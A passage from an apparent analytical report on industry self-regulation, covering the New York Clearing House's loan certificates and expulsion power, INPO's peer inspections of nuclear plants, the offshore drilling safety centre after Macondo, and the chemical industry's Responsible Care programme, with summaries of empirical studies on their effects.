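4. The members that accepted the certificates earned interest from the borrower, at 6% to 10% a year.
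5. The borrower got its collateral back when it paid off the certificates.

The face value of the collateral could far exceed the loan. In the panic of 1907, the Mechanics & Traders Bank pledged assets with a face value of $6.4 million for $2.1 million of certificates. Hoag, in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, points out that the money generally came from other members rather than a central lender. The interest encouraged banks with spare cash to share it and discouraged the rest from borrowing more than they needed. In 1890, when 24 of the 66 members borrowed, the association charged 6% plus a quarter of a percent for each month that a certificate remained unpaid. *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*, an account of that year's rescue, reports that the association also disclosed who the borrowers were.

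If a borrower failed and its collateral did not cover the debt, the other members shared the loss in proportion to their capital. For example, if a bank failed owing $2 million and its collateral sold for $1.4 million, a member with 5% of the association's capital would pay $30,000 of the $600,000 shortfall. These members were rival bankers, who could demand to see the borrower's books and vote to expel it. The association issued certificates eight times before the panic of 1907 and, according to a history that Yue and Ingram cite, lost no money on them.

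### What a member could lose

An expelled member lost access to the daily clearing and any claim to emergency loans. It would probably lose its depositors too, since they would take expulsion as a sign that the bank was unsound. The association's manager told the House committee that even a rumour of a bank losing its clearing privileges was sure to cause a run.

A committee of five bank presidents ran the association from day to day, and a majority of members could expel a bank. The House committee read the rules to mean that the members need not give a reason and the bank could not appeal, although the manager said that the constitution listed the grounds for expulsion. Refusing to share the burden in a crisis was one offence that could lead to suspension or expulsion.

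The loss could come quickly. Banks too small to join could clear their cheques through a member, on terms that the association controlled. In October 1907, the committee told one member, the Oriental Bank, to stop clearing for two banks in Brooklyn. Both closed within a day or two, although one had just raised its balance at the Oriental to the $500,000 that its president believed the committee had asked for. A full member had more protection than those two banks, but it also risked its entire franchise value, and the loss would come too soon for discounting to matter.

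### Fewer failures among members

Yue, Luo and Ingram (2009), in *The Strength of a Weak Institution*, followed Manhattan's commercial banks from 1840 to 1980 to measure the association's effect. They found that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, even after accounting for the association picking stronger banks in the first place. Members also avoided very risky business, which suggests that the rules changed how they behaved and that emergency loans do not explain the whole result.

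Yue and Ingram draw on this research to argue that the association limited the spread of lost confidence, which also helped non-members. While the association regulated, Manhattan's banks as a whole failed less often than before, and no more often than under government regulation after 1914. The number of banks roughly doubled between 1853 and 1913.

The evidence for this wider benefit is weaker. The researchers counted bank failures but did not measure confidence or trace how runs spread. The period before the association was also unusually bad. States had been chartering banks freely with little supervision, and about half of those banks failed. Some of the later improvement may be due to federal law, which raised the reserve standards for national banks in the 1860s.

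Yue and Ingram name five conditions behind the association's success:

1. The banks were already cooperating every day to clear cheques, which gave them a basis for regulating themselves.
2. Interest on loan certificates rewarded the banks that helped and discouraged others from leaning on them.
3. The association could inspect its members, punish them and exclude them.
4. The bankers belonged to a close community in which news travelled fast, and a banker who cheated risked his social connections as well as his business.
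5. Government offered no remedy for panics, which left room for a private one. That room shrank when reformers came to see the state as the proper regulator.

An industry body today could copy the second and third conditions, as far as antitrust law allows, but an industry cannot control the fifth. The first and fourth depended on a few dozen firms working in one city, and even in banking no nationwide clearing house ever emerged.

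### The panic of 1907

From the late 1890s, New York's banks faced serious competition from trust companies, which had started out managing money for the wealthy but now took deposits and made loans much as banks did. Trust companies did not have to hold the cash reserves required of banks, which were 15% of deposits for state-chartered banks and 25% for national banks. The banks complained that this was unfair. It was also dangerous, because depositors could run on a trust company too.

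In 1903, the association told trust companies that cleared through its members to hold a 15% cash reserve. Rather than comply, most stopped using the clearing house. The threat of exclusion works only on firms that need the clearing house, and the trust companies had decided they could do without it. Their combined deposits and assets eventually exceeded those of the association's members.

On 16 October 1907, a group of speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors ran on the banks and trust companies that had financed them. The New York Clearing House helped three of its members. On 22 October, the Knickerbocker Trust Company, the third-largest trust company in New York, asked for an urgent loan. The Clearing House's committee refused, saying that it protected only its members' depositors, and the Knickerbocker failed. Ten banks and trust companies in the New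 York area failed between that day and 25 October, and the runs spread to national banks.

The association issued $101 million of loan certificates in the two months from 26 October. Tallman and Moen (2010), in *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort*, found that the dominant national banks were crucial in supplying cash through these certificates. The system for helping members therefore still worked, but it covered too little of the market. In *Close but Not a Central Bank*, Moen and Tallman conclude that New York's large banks behaved much like a central bank in the panics of 1884 and 1890, but less so in the more severe panics.

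### How exclusion hurt the members

About 90% of Manhattan's banks belonged to the association in 1853, but fewer than 40% of Manhattan's banks and trust companies did by 1907. Over that time, the association raised its minimum capital requirement tenfold, to $1 million, and large banks increasingly held its most powerful posts. The association's manager later admitted that its policy was to let in only large banks.

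Yue and colleagues tested whether this narrowing endangered the members themselves. They studied all 240 banks and trust companies headquartered in Manhattan between 1853 and 1913. To make members and outsiders more comparable, they estimated how likely each institution was to be a member from its size, capital, lending and other traits, then gave more weight to those whose actual status was unexpected.

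Members were less likely to fail than outsiders, but their advantage shrank as the share of banks and trust companies outside the association grew. A 14-percentage-point rise in that share multiplied a member's odds of failing by 2.5. The study's estimates imply that the advantage disappears once the share reaches about 58%, and by 1907 it was above 60%. The exact threshold is uncertain, and much else in New York banking changed during the decades when the share grew. But banks probably did not stay out because membership had lost its value, since about four in five outsiders were trust companies or banks too small to qualify.

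The researchers also recorded which banks shared directors or executives. When members had more of these ties with each other, banks across Manhattan failed more often, while the best-connected members failed less. Ties through social clubs showed little such effect. When the researchers analysed clubs, directors and exclusion together for the years after 1900, the harm from exclusion was still statistically clear, but the advantage of the best-connected members was not.

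### Whom the power to expel protected

The bankers who decided which banks to exclude competed with the banks they judged. Weiman finds in *The National Banking Acts and the Transformation of New York Banking* that, in the years after the Civil War, established banks were already using the association's admission decisions to respond to new rivals.

The association also used its power for purposes unrelated to safety. It set the fees that members charged customers for collecting cheques from other towns, a service in which the clearing house played no part. A bank that broke this rule paid a $5,000 fine the first time and faced expulsion the second. Breaking a price-fixing rule or a reserve requirement could ruin a bank, so members had as much reason to obey one as the other.

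Rivals also sat on the committees that decided on emergency loans. Two of the ten men who ruled on the Mechanics & Traders Bank's request for certificates in 1907 were officers of the Corn Exchange Bank. The two banks had branches near each other in three places. The Mechanics & Traders got the certificates, but in January 1908 the clearing-house committee told it and three other banks to pay them off by a deadline. Newspapers printed the news, depositors ran on the banks, and the banks closed. The Mechanics & Traders repaid the association in full within 40 days, and some years later the Corn Exchange took over at least one of its former offices. The House of Representatives committee said that it did not suspect the two officers of seeking an advantage. A leading member of the association's committee, who had been away at the time, called the notice a mistake.

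The power to expel seems to have protected both depositors and the owners of member banks while most banks belonged to the association. As membership narrowed to large banks, the public benefited less, but the members kept their power over competitors. Yue and colleagues (2009) found that membership of the association had reduced bank failures more than membership of the Federal Reserve did, but that the banks it had excluded were better off under government regulation.

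The House committee wanted clearing houses to admit any sound bank, courts to be able to review refusals and expulsions, and public officials to review decisions on loan certificates. The chairman of the association's own committee testified that he had no objection to needing a regulator's approval before expelling a bank. Requiring approval would have made it harder to use expulsion against a competitor, but it would also have slowed a penalty that owed much of its force to its speed.

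## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and the attempt to copy it offshore

The bankers who ran the New York Clearing House could ruin a competitor by expelling it. American electric utilities in the 1970s had much less to gain from that power. Most sold electricity in their own territory at state-approved prices, so a utility won no customers when a neighbour's nuclear reactor closed. But a neighbour's accident could close the utility's own reactors, and the utilities saw how that might happen after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

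### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) puts the losses in the billions of dollars, counting the wrecked plant, the cleanup and the lawsuits. The undamaged Unit 1 did not run again until late 1985. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied nuclear power as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, blames the public's reaction to Three Mile Island for keeping the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than thirty years.

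The public judged the utilities as a group and had good reason to suspect that they shared a weakness. A few manufacturers had designed nearly all the reactors, and in 1979 the whole industry had only 12 full-scale control-room simulators for training operators. Owners also had no other use for a reactor, so if the government closed one, its owner lost most of what it had spent building it.

The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the utilities' position. Officials told Rees that each utility had operated in isolation before the Three Mile Island accident. Afterwards the utilities organised, partly because they now saw any badly run utility as a threat to all the others.

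A presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal ones. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board was mostly utility chief executives. By the end of 1980, every American utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined.

### Inspection by peers

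INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years when the oil spill commission described it in 2011. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up their findings and going over them with INPO's president.

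The inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim only at completing them. It matched the industry's salaries, which a federal agency could not do, and charged each utility according to how many reactors it owned. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

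INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every year, usually in November, its president met the heads of the 26 utilities in a private room at a conference and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner during the conference, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

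Within months of an inspection, a low grade embarrassed the chief executive who controlled the plant's budget. Few penalties in banking were so well targeted. A low grade also brought help, since other chief executives could lend staff to a struggling plant.

### Insurance and the shared bill

A site with a low grade also paid more for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to their own sites, the cost of decontaminating them, and losses from interrupted power production. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, but not copy them, and NEIL charged sites with top grades less.

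NEIL also required its members to belong to INPO or to show that they would get equally good oversight elsewhere, which no utility had ever tried to do. The commission expected that if a utility left INPO, NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping it. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their sites, so a utility without this insurance would have struggled to keep its reactors running.

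Like deposit insurance, this cover creates moral hazard, but NEIL can charge each site for its own risk because INPO has already done the inspecting. Its owners also have a reason to insist on that, because they would otherwise be subsidising their most careless member. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a similar scheme for AI developers. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

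The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 separately covers harm to the public and limits what reactor owners can owe after an accident. The owner's ordinary liability insurance pays first. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay a retrospective premium, which is charged only after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the cover that the Act then required at about $660 million, made up of $160 million of ordinary insurance and $5 million from each of about 100 reactors.

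Congress raised the maximum charge to $63 million per reactor in 1988, and adjustments for inflation have since brought it to about $158 million. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to want other companies' plants inspected. But the charge does little to deter a careless company, which pays the same amount per reactor as careful ones.

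The charge was also too small to explain why the utilities founded INPO. In 1987, one utility with a closed plant was spending an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity alone. The utilities most feared closure, and the power to close reactors belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

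### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the closed plant, which had two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. The case showed whether an institute run by utility executives would act against one of their own companies.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. According to a timeline of the case compiled mostly from press reports by Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a local campaign group, INPO counted 431 shortcomings at the end of 1985, 141 of them in how staff did their work. In January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that nothing would improve until the chairman himself acknowledged the need for change.

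The NRC's judgments were inconsistent. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000, but that same month it reported that well-qualified people with a positive attitude to safety ran the plant. On 31 March 1987 it ordered both reactors shut down because operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty.

INPO returned in October 1987 and found more than 6,000 open maintenance requests. In one control room, 22 of the 23 drawings its inspectors checked were out of date. Philadelphia Electric announced a reorganisation that month, and in January 1988 Pate rejected it because most of the managers who had failed still held the key posts. He called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president resigned in February, and the chairman retired in April. The NRC did not approve a restart until April 1989.

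In August 1988 the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million. Press estimates put the shutdown's cost to the company at $250 million to $300 million, at least 200 times the fine. Most of that paid for replacement power. The state added a penalty of $46 million, and shareholders and the plant's co-owners sued. But customers might have borne some of the loss, because the company asked to recover $107 million through higher rates.

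INPO did act against a member, and utility executives took note. But more than two years passed between its first warnings and the shutdown, and the NRC closed the plant. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, while TMIA's timeline shows that the NRC had its own complaints. Pate's letters of 1986 and 1988 made much the same argument about management. The second, sent after the reactors had been idle for nine months, led to executives losing their jobs. INPO seems to have needed the regulator's power to make its criticism effective.

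### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

Meltdowns are too rare to analyze statistically, so researchers study smaller events that might lead to one. David and colleagues chose unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the reactor. A scram at high power strains the equipment, and every scram relies on safety systems that might fail. The researchers followed 47 reactors, all in service before 1976, through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991.

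Simple counts can mislead, because a reactor that spends more of the year switched off has fewer chances to fail. The study therefore estimated the risk that a reactor would stop unexpectedly on day t of a run:

risk(t) = baseline(t) × exp(a + b × x)

The baseline is the way risk changes over the course of a run, which is common to all reactors. The term x stands for circumstances such as the time since refuelling and the length of the last outage, and b measures their effect. The term a is a separate number for each reactor in each period, and measures how risky that reactor was compared with others in similar circumstances.

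| Period | Average run before any shutdown | Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 days | 100 |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | 80 |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | 51 |

The risk fell clearly at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose clearly at none. The reactors with the worst records before the accident improved most, as one would expect if the industry put pressure on its weakest members. But some of that improvement may be chance, because reactors that had unusually bad luck before the accident would probably have done better afterward anyway.

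The study cannot show how much of the change was due to INPO. After the accident the NRC ordered new control-room designs and more training, inspected plants more often, and in the late 1980s kept several closed for years. The number of full-scale simulators rose from 12 to 71 between 1979 and 1988, but both organisations had pushed for better training. Every nuclear utility joined INPO within about a year, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did to measure the effect of the New York Clearing House, which many banks never joined.

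Some separate evidence supports a role for the regulator in safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. A 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer events per month. This is a correlation, but it held when the analysis controlled for many other differences between reactors.

Fewer unplanned outages may also be weak evidence of a lower risk of disaster. Before the accident, Unit 1 at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage of the 47 reactors, at a quarter of the average, yet the same company ran the unit that melted. At Peach Bottom, neither reactor's outage risk had clearly fallen by the last period, although that period covers time both before and after the shutdown.

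### New owners

American reactors also became much more productive. In 1980 they generated about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. That share rose to 66% in 1990 and has been around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed by reducing breakdowns, but part of the rise came from a change in reactor ownership midway through the period.

From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting electricity prices, and utilities sold or spun off about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale markets. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* summarises research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who linked these changes to a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer days of outage. Customers often paid for replacement power when a regulated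 utility's reactor stood idle, but under the new owners the shareholders paid for it.

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared safety trends at reactors that changed owners with trends over the same years at reactors that did not. Hausman counted unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and measured workers' radiation exposure. By these measures, the reactors with new owners became, if anything, safer. All the reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC throughout, so neither body explains the difference.

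Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined this kind of research and corrected what they saw as problems in its data and methods. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that safety improved is therefore weak, but safety does not seem to have got worse either, even though the reactors ran for more of the year.

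Hausman suggests that a reactor with low running costs earns so much while operating that its owner has a strong reason to prevent anything that might close it. That reasoning depends on a regulator able and willing to shut unsafe plants. It may also fail at a plant about to close for good, because the owner has few future profits to protect and might skip repairs, much as the failing thrifts of the 1980s gambled with their deposits.

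### Davis-Besse and the secret grades

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had still held back the water, at roughly 150 times normal air pressure. NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February.

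The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost its owner, FirstEnergy, about $600 million. The company also paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the company had so much to lose.

The regulator also failed at Davis-Besse. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*, most of them were about how the agency should enforce its existing rules. INPO's inspectors must have visited the site while the acid was causing corrosion, since they went to every plant about every two years. But INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential, so people living near the plant could not find out what the inspectors thought of it.

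The case for secrecy is that people admit more to an inspector if the press and opposing lawyers will not read what they said. INPO also shares the lessons from its inspections with the industry, without naming the site. Chief executives might be less willing to discuss a competitor's rating of 4, or their own, if the rating could move a share price.

Critics object that the public has to trust the industry's own account. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. In 1988, Pennsylvania's governor had to order Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over their files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and the state got access only under an agreement reached five months after the order. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to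 withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them.

Secrecy leaves enforcement to other utilities, the insurer and the NRC. If all of them hesitate, customers and investors cannot apply pressure instead, because they do not know that anything is wrong.

### The proposal for offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, gave Congress the findings of the presidential commission they had led. They blamed management failures at BP, which was in charge of the well, and at its contractors Transocean and Halliburton. Many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely also saved the companies time and money, whether or not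 that was the intent.

BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. During those years, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers there had measured and rewarded preventing personal injuries while neglecting hazards that could destroy a plant.

The oil industry already wrote many of its own safety standards through the American Petroleum Institute (API), and the federal government adopted many of them as regulations. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards had fallen to a level almost any operator could meet. The API was also the industry's main lobbyist. For years it had resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete system for managing safety, although many of those companies already worked under such rules in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked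 offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters.

The commission recommended a new safety institute, independent of the API. The institute's staff would audit companies with the help of experts on loan, as INPO's did, and companies would report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of access to offshore oil, which belongs to the public. That would have given the institute more power over its members than INPO had, since no law made a utility join INPO.

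### Why oil companies were harder to bind

INPO dealt with 26 utilities that ran a small number of reactor designs at 66 fixed sites. Drilling rigs move from well to well, the geology changes each time, and one well can involve an operator, a rig owner and several contractors. The head of the federal offshore regulator warned that companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology. Oil executives also worried that acting together on safety could bring accusations of breaking antitrust law. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* said these objections ruled out copying much of INPO, but called the idea of an industry safety body intriguing.

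The commission replied in part that nuclear utilities had also been fragmented until Three Mile Island gave them a reason to cooperate. Macondo might have given oil companies a similar reason, because the government responded by halting deepwater drilling for everyone. But oil companies can move their rigs to other countries, which utilities cannot do with reactors, so a closure of the Gulf threatened a smaller share of a large oil company's business.

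Liability was also weaker offshore. Federal law capped most damages from a spill at $75 million, with exceptions such as gross negligence or the violation of a safety rule. Companies had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, while Macondo's costs ran to tens of billions. BP could set aside $20 billion for claims. Smaller operators, which made up much of the Gulf industry, would probably have gone bankrupt after an accident of that size, and claimants could not have collected all they were owed. Other companies owed nothing comparable to the nuclear industry's retrospective premium. Insurers raised their prices after the spill, by up to half for deepwater rigs, but they had no inspection grades to help them distinguish careful drillers from careless ones.

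The regulator could not make up for this. In the Gulf it had about one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities, against one for every five in the Pacific, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Regulatory Reform* (2012). Work at Macondo could continue without anyone at the agency reviewing the pressure test that should have revealed the danger. If an offshore version of INPO had found a problem as serious as the one at Peach Bottom, it would have been reporting it to a much weaker regulator than the one INPO worked with.

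### The Center for Offshore Safety

The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the API in 2011, although the commission had advised against putting it there. Graham and Reilly had told Congress that the API was the wrong organisation to drive a change in safety because it made decisions by consensus and had a record of opposing reform.

The Center accredits outside firms to audit how a company manages safety instead of sending its own inspection teams, and the company chooses and pays its auditor. The Center also collects data on accidents and near misses and shares good practice. It cannot stop a rig from drilling, and no law requires a company to join.

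Some of the pressure has come from the government instead. A federal rule that took effect in November 2011 made companies adopt a full safety management system. The API had resisted this kind of requirement, although the rule drew its contents from an API standard. Operators must be audited at least every three years, and a later rule required an accredited outside firm to lead the audits. These requirements apply whether or not a company belongs to the Center.

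The Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011) described an expert report that questioned how serious and sustained the effort would be, given that oil companies had spent twenty years shrinking and outsourcing their research. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, companies had pledged large sums for research into cleaning up spills, but the oil spill commission found that they soon forgot the pledge.

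The Center publishes yearly safety figures that pool its members' results without naming the companies. Readers can follow the group's average, but they cannot tell which members are dangerous or whether joining made any of them safer than the companies that stayed out.

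## The chemical industry's Responsible Care: a shared reputation without penalties

In 1989, American chemical companies put their trade association in charge of a safety programme called Responsible Care, two decades before the oil industry took the same step. Like the Center for Offshore Safety, Responsible Care could not shut down a dangerous site. Each chemical plant had to report its toxic releases to the federal government, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they could not do for nuclear utilities or offshore drillers.

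### Bhopal and the industry's name

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at 3,000 to 10,000, and other estimates reach 20,000. Another leak followed at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia.

Other chemical companies quickly came under suspicion. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that involved chemicals, even if its operations posed no danger to the public. Union Carbide's chairman called Bhopal a problem for the whole industry. This view suited his company, but its competitors shared it. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled realising that his company could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

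Opinion polls suggest that they were right to worry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The industry therefore met Evans and Guinnane's condition for a shared reputation, that the public cannot tell the firms apart.

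### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. Sulphuric acid makers had founded it in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Its members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and from then on a company had to take part to belong to the association.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products. Much of this went beyond the law, since government rules in 1988 covered only 13% of the programme's activities.

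The codes identified what a company should manage but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste and releases without specifying how large they should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on persuasion, including regional meetings at which the heads of leading companies pressed those falling behind.

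A member that ignored the codes therefore risked some embarrassment in front of its peers, and only if it reported its own failings honestly. INPO also relied on embarrassment, but it sent its own inspectors to every plant and could report serious problems to the regulator.

### Who joined

A programme with few penalties may attract the firms with the most to hide, a problem known as adverse selection. A polluter that has an accident or faces a lawsuit can point to its membership as evidence that it followed the industry's accepted practice.

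To find out which firms joined Responsible Care, King and Lenox assembled data on 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The data on pollution came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of what each plant emits. Adding up the pounds would be misleading, because the register includes both chemical weapons and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by how little of each a plant could spill before it had to report an emergency:

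weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity in pounds)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and each narrow line of business, the researchers then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. They classed a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than this, and clean if it emitted less.

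Firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were large, specialised in chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. These firms lose most when the industry's reputation suffers. But firms that polluted more than others of their type also joined more often, as did firms in more polluting lines of business. The programme seems to have attracted both companies that wanted to repair the industry's reputation and companies that wanted to use it to protect their own.

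King and Lenox could not rule out an alternative explanation, that members reported their emissions more carefully than other firms and so looked dirtier than they were. But they found little sign that dirty firms rushed to join or clean ones left in protest, making the membership worse over time.

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations. They found that firms that polluted more tended to join where an association had no explicit sanctions, and that a believable threat of expulsion helped to keep them out.

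### Whether members cleaned up faster

Even a programme that attracts dirty firms would be useful if it made them cleaner. The chemical industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

After Responsible Care began in 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme, which would mean that it improved non-members' conduct more than members'.

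The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the gap between members' and non-members' rates of improvement relative to their type was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test had limited power to detect a difference.

King and Lenox conclude that opportunism outweighed any good the programme's meetings, shared advice and peer pressure might have done. They propose that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", because an industry's own association may be biased and an outsider without good information cannot tell whom to punish. These outsiders could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with access to each firm's figures.

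They also distinguish a damaged reputation from a damaged fishery. Fishermen who take too many fish have fewer to catch later, and advertising can't restore the stock. Chemical companies set out to restore the public's trust, which a trade association can do by improving the industry's image without changing what its plants emit.

### Accidents that stopped hurting competitors

Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care had protected the industry's reputation. They searched newspapers for chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had killed or injured someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then measured how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations had moved from their expected values five days after an accident at another firm. If a share that would normally have risen by 2% rose by only 1%, they counted a 1% loss.

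| Period | Typical loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the start of Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After the start of Responsible Care | Negligible |

A loss of 1.1% is large for a company that had done nothing wrong. Over the whole period, the firms that had the accidents lost only about 1% on average.

Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal did not explain the pattern better than the programme did, as it might have if public fear had simply faded. Many other things changed around 1990, but the improvement was concentrated in accidents at firms that belonged to the association. Before the programme, those accidents harmed competitors more than accidents at other firms did, and this extra harm disappeared afterwards. This makes it more likely that the programme itself had an effect, although accidents explained only 1%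 to 2% of the variation in share prices.

Members gained no more from this protection than non-members did. A company outside the association avoided the cost of the programme and still suffered less when a member had an accident, so it had an incentive to free ride.

Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people information. Companies held thousands of plant tours, advertised heavily and improved an emergency centre that advised firefighters and others about the chemicals they faced. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears, though he did not expect the plant to be safe all the time. Somebody who already understands a plant's risks learns less from an accident there, and has less reason to conclude that every other plant has hidden risks.

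The plants may not have been as safe as the tours suggested, because the emissions data don't show that members behaved better than other firms. The programme may therefore have protected the industry's reputation without improving its members' conduct. It could even have made self-regulation harder to sustain. Between Bhopal and the start of the programme, a company worth $10 billion could expect to lose about $110 million when a competitor had an accident, so it had good reason to press competitors to be careful. By the 1990s it could expect to lose almost nothing. Reactor owners policed one another because an accident at one company's plant could still hurt the rest, and Responsible Care seems to have removed much of this shared risk, which had brought chemical companies together in the first place.

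However, members might have prevented accidents without reducing their toxic emissions, in which case investors were right to worry less.

### Later studies of pollution and accidents

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined both outcomes, using data for 1988 to 2001. They thought King and Lenox had not adequately accounted for firms choosing whether to join. An effective programme will look useless if the firms that join find pollution hardest to cut, and a useless one will look effective if its members would have cut pollution anyway.

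To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, researchers needed something that influenced whether a firm joined but did not directly influence pollution at the plant they were studying. One solution was to look at the firm's other plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow has then done part of what Responsible Care requires, so joining takes less additional work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, even though nothing else has changed in Louisiana. Researchers can then estimate how membership affects pollution at the Louisiana plant.

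Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this approach to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

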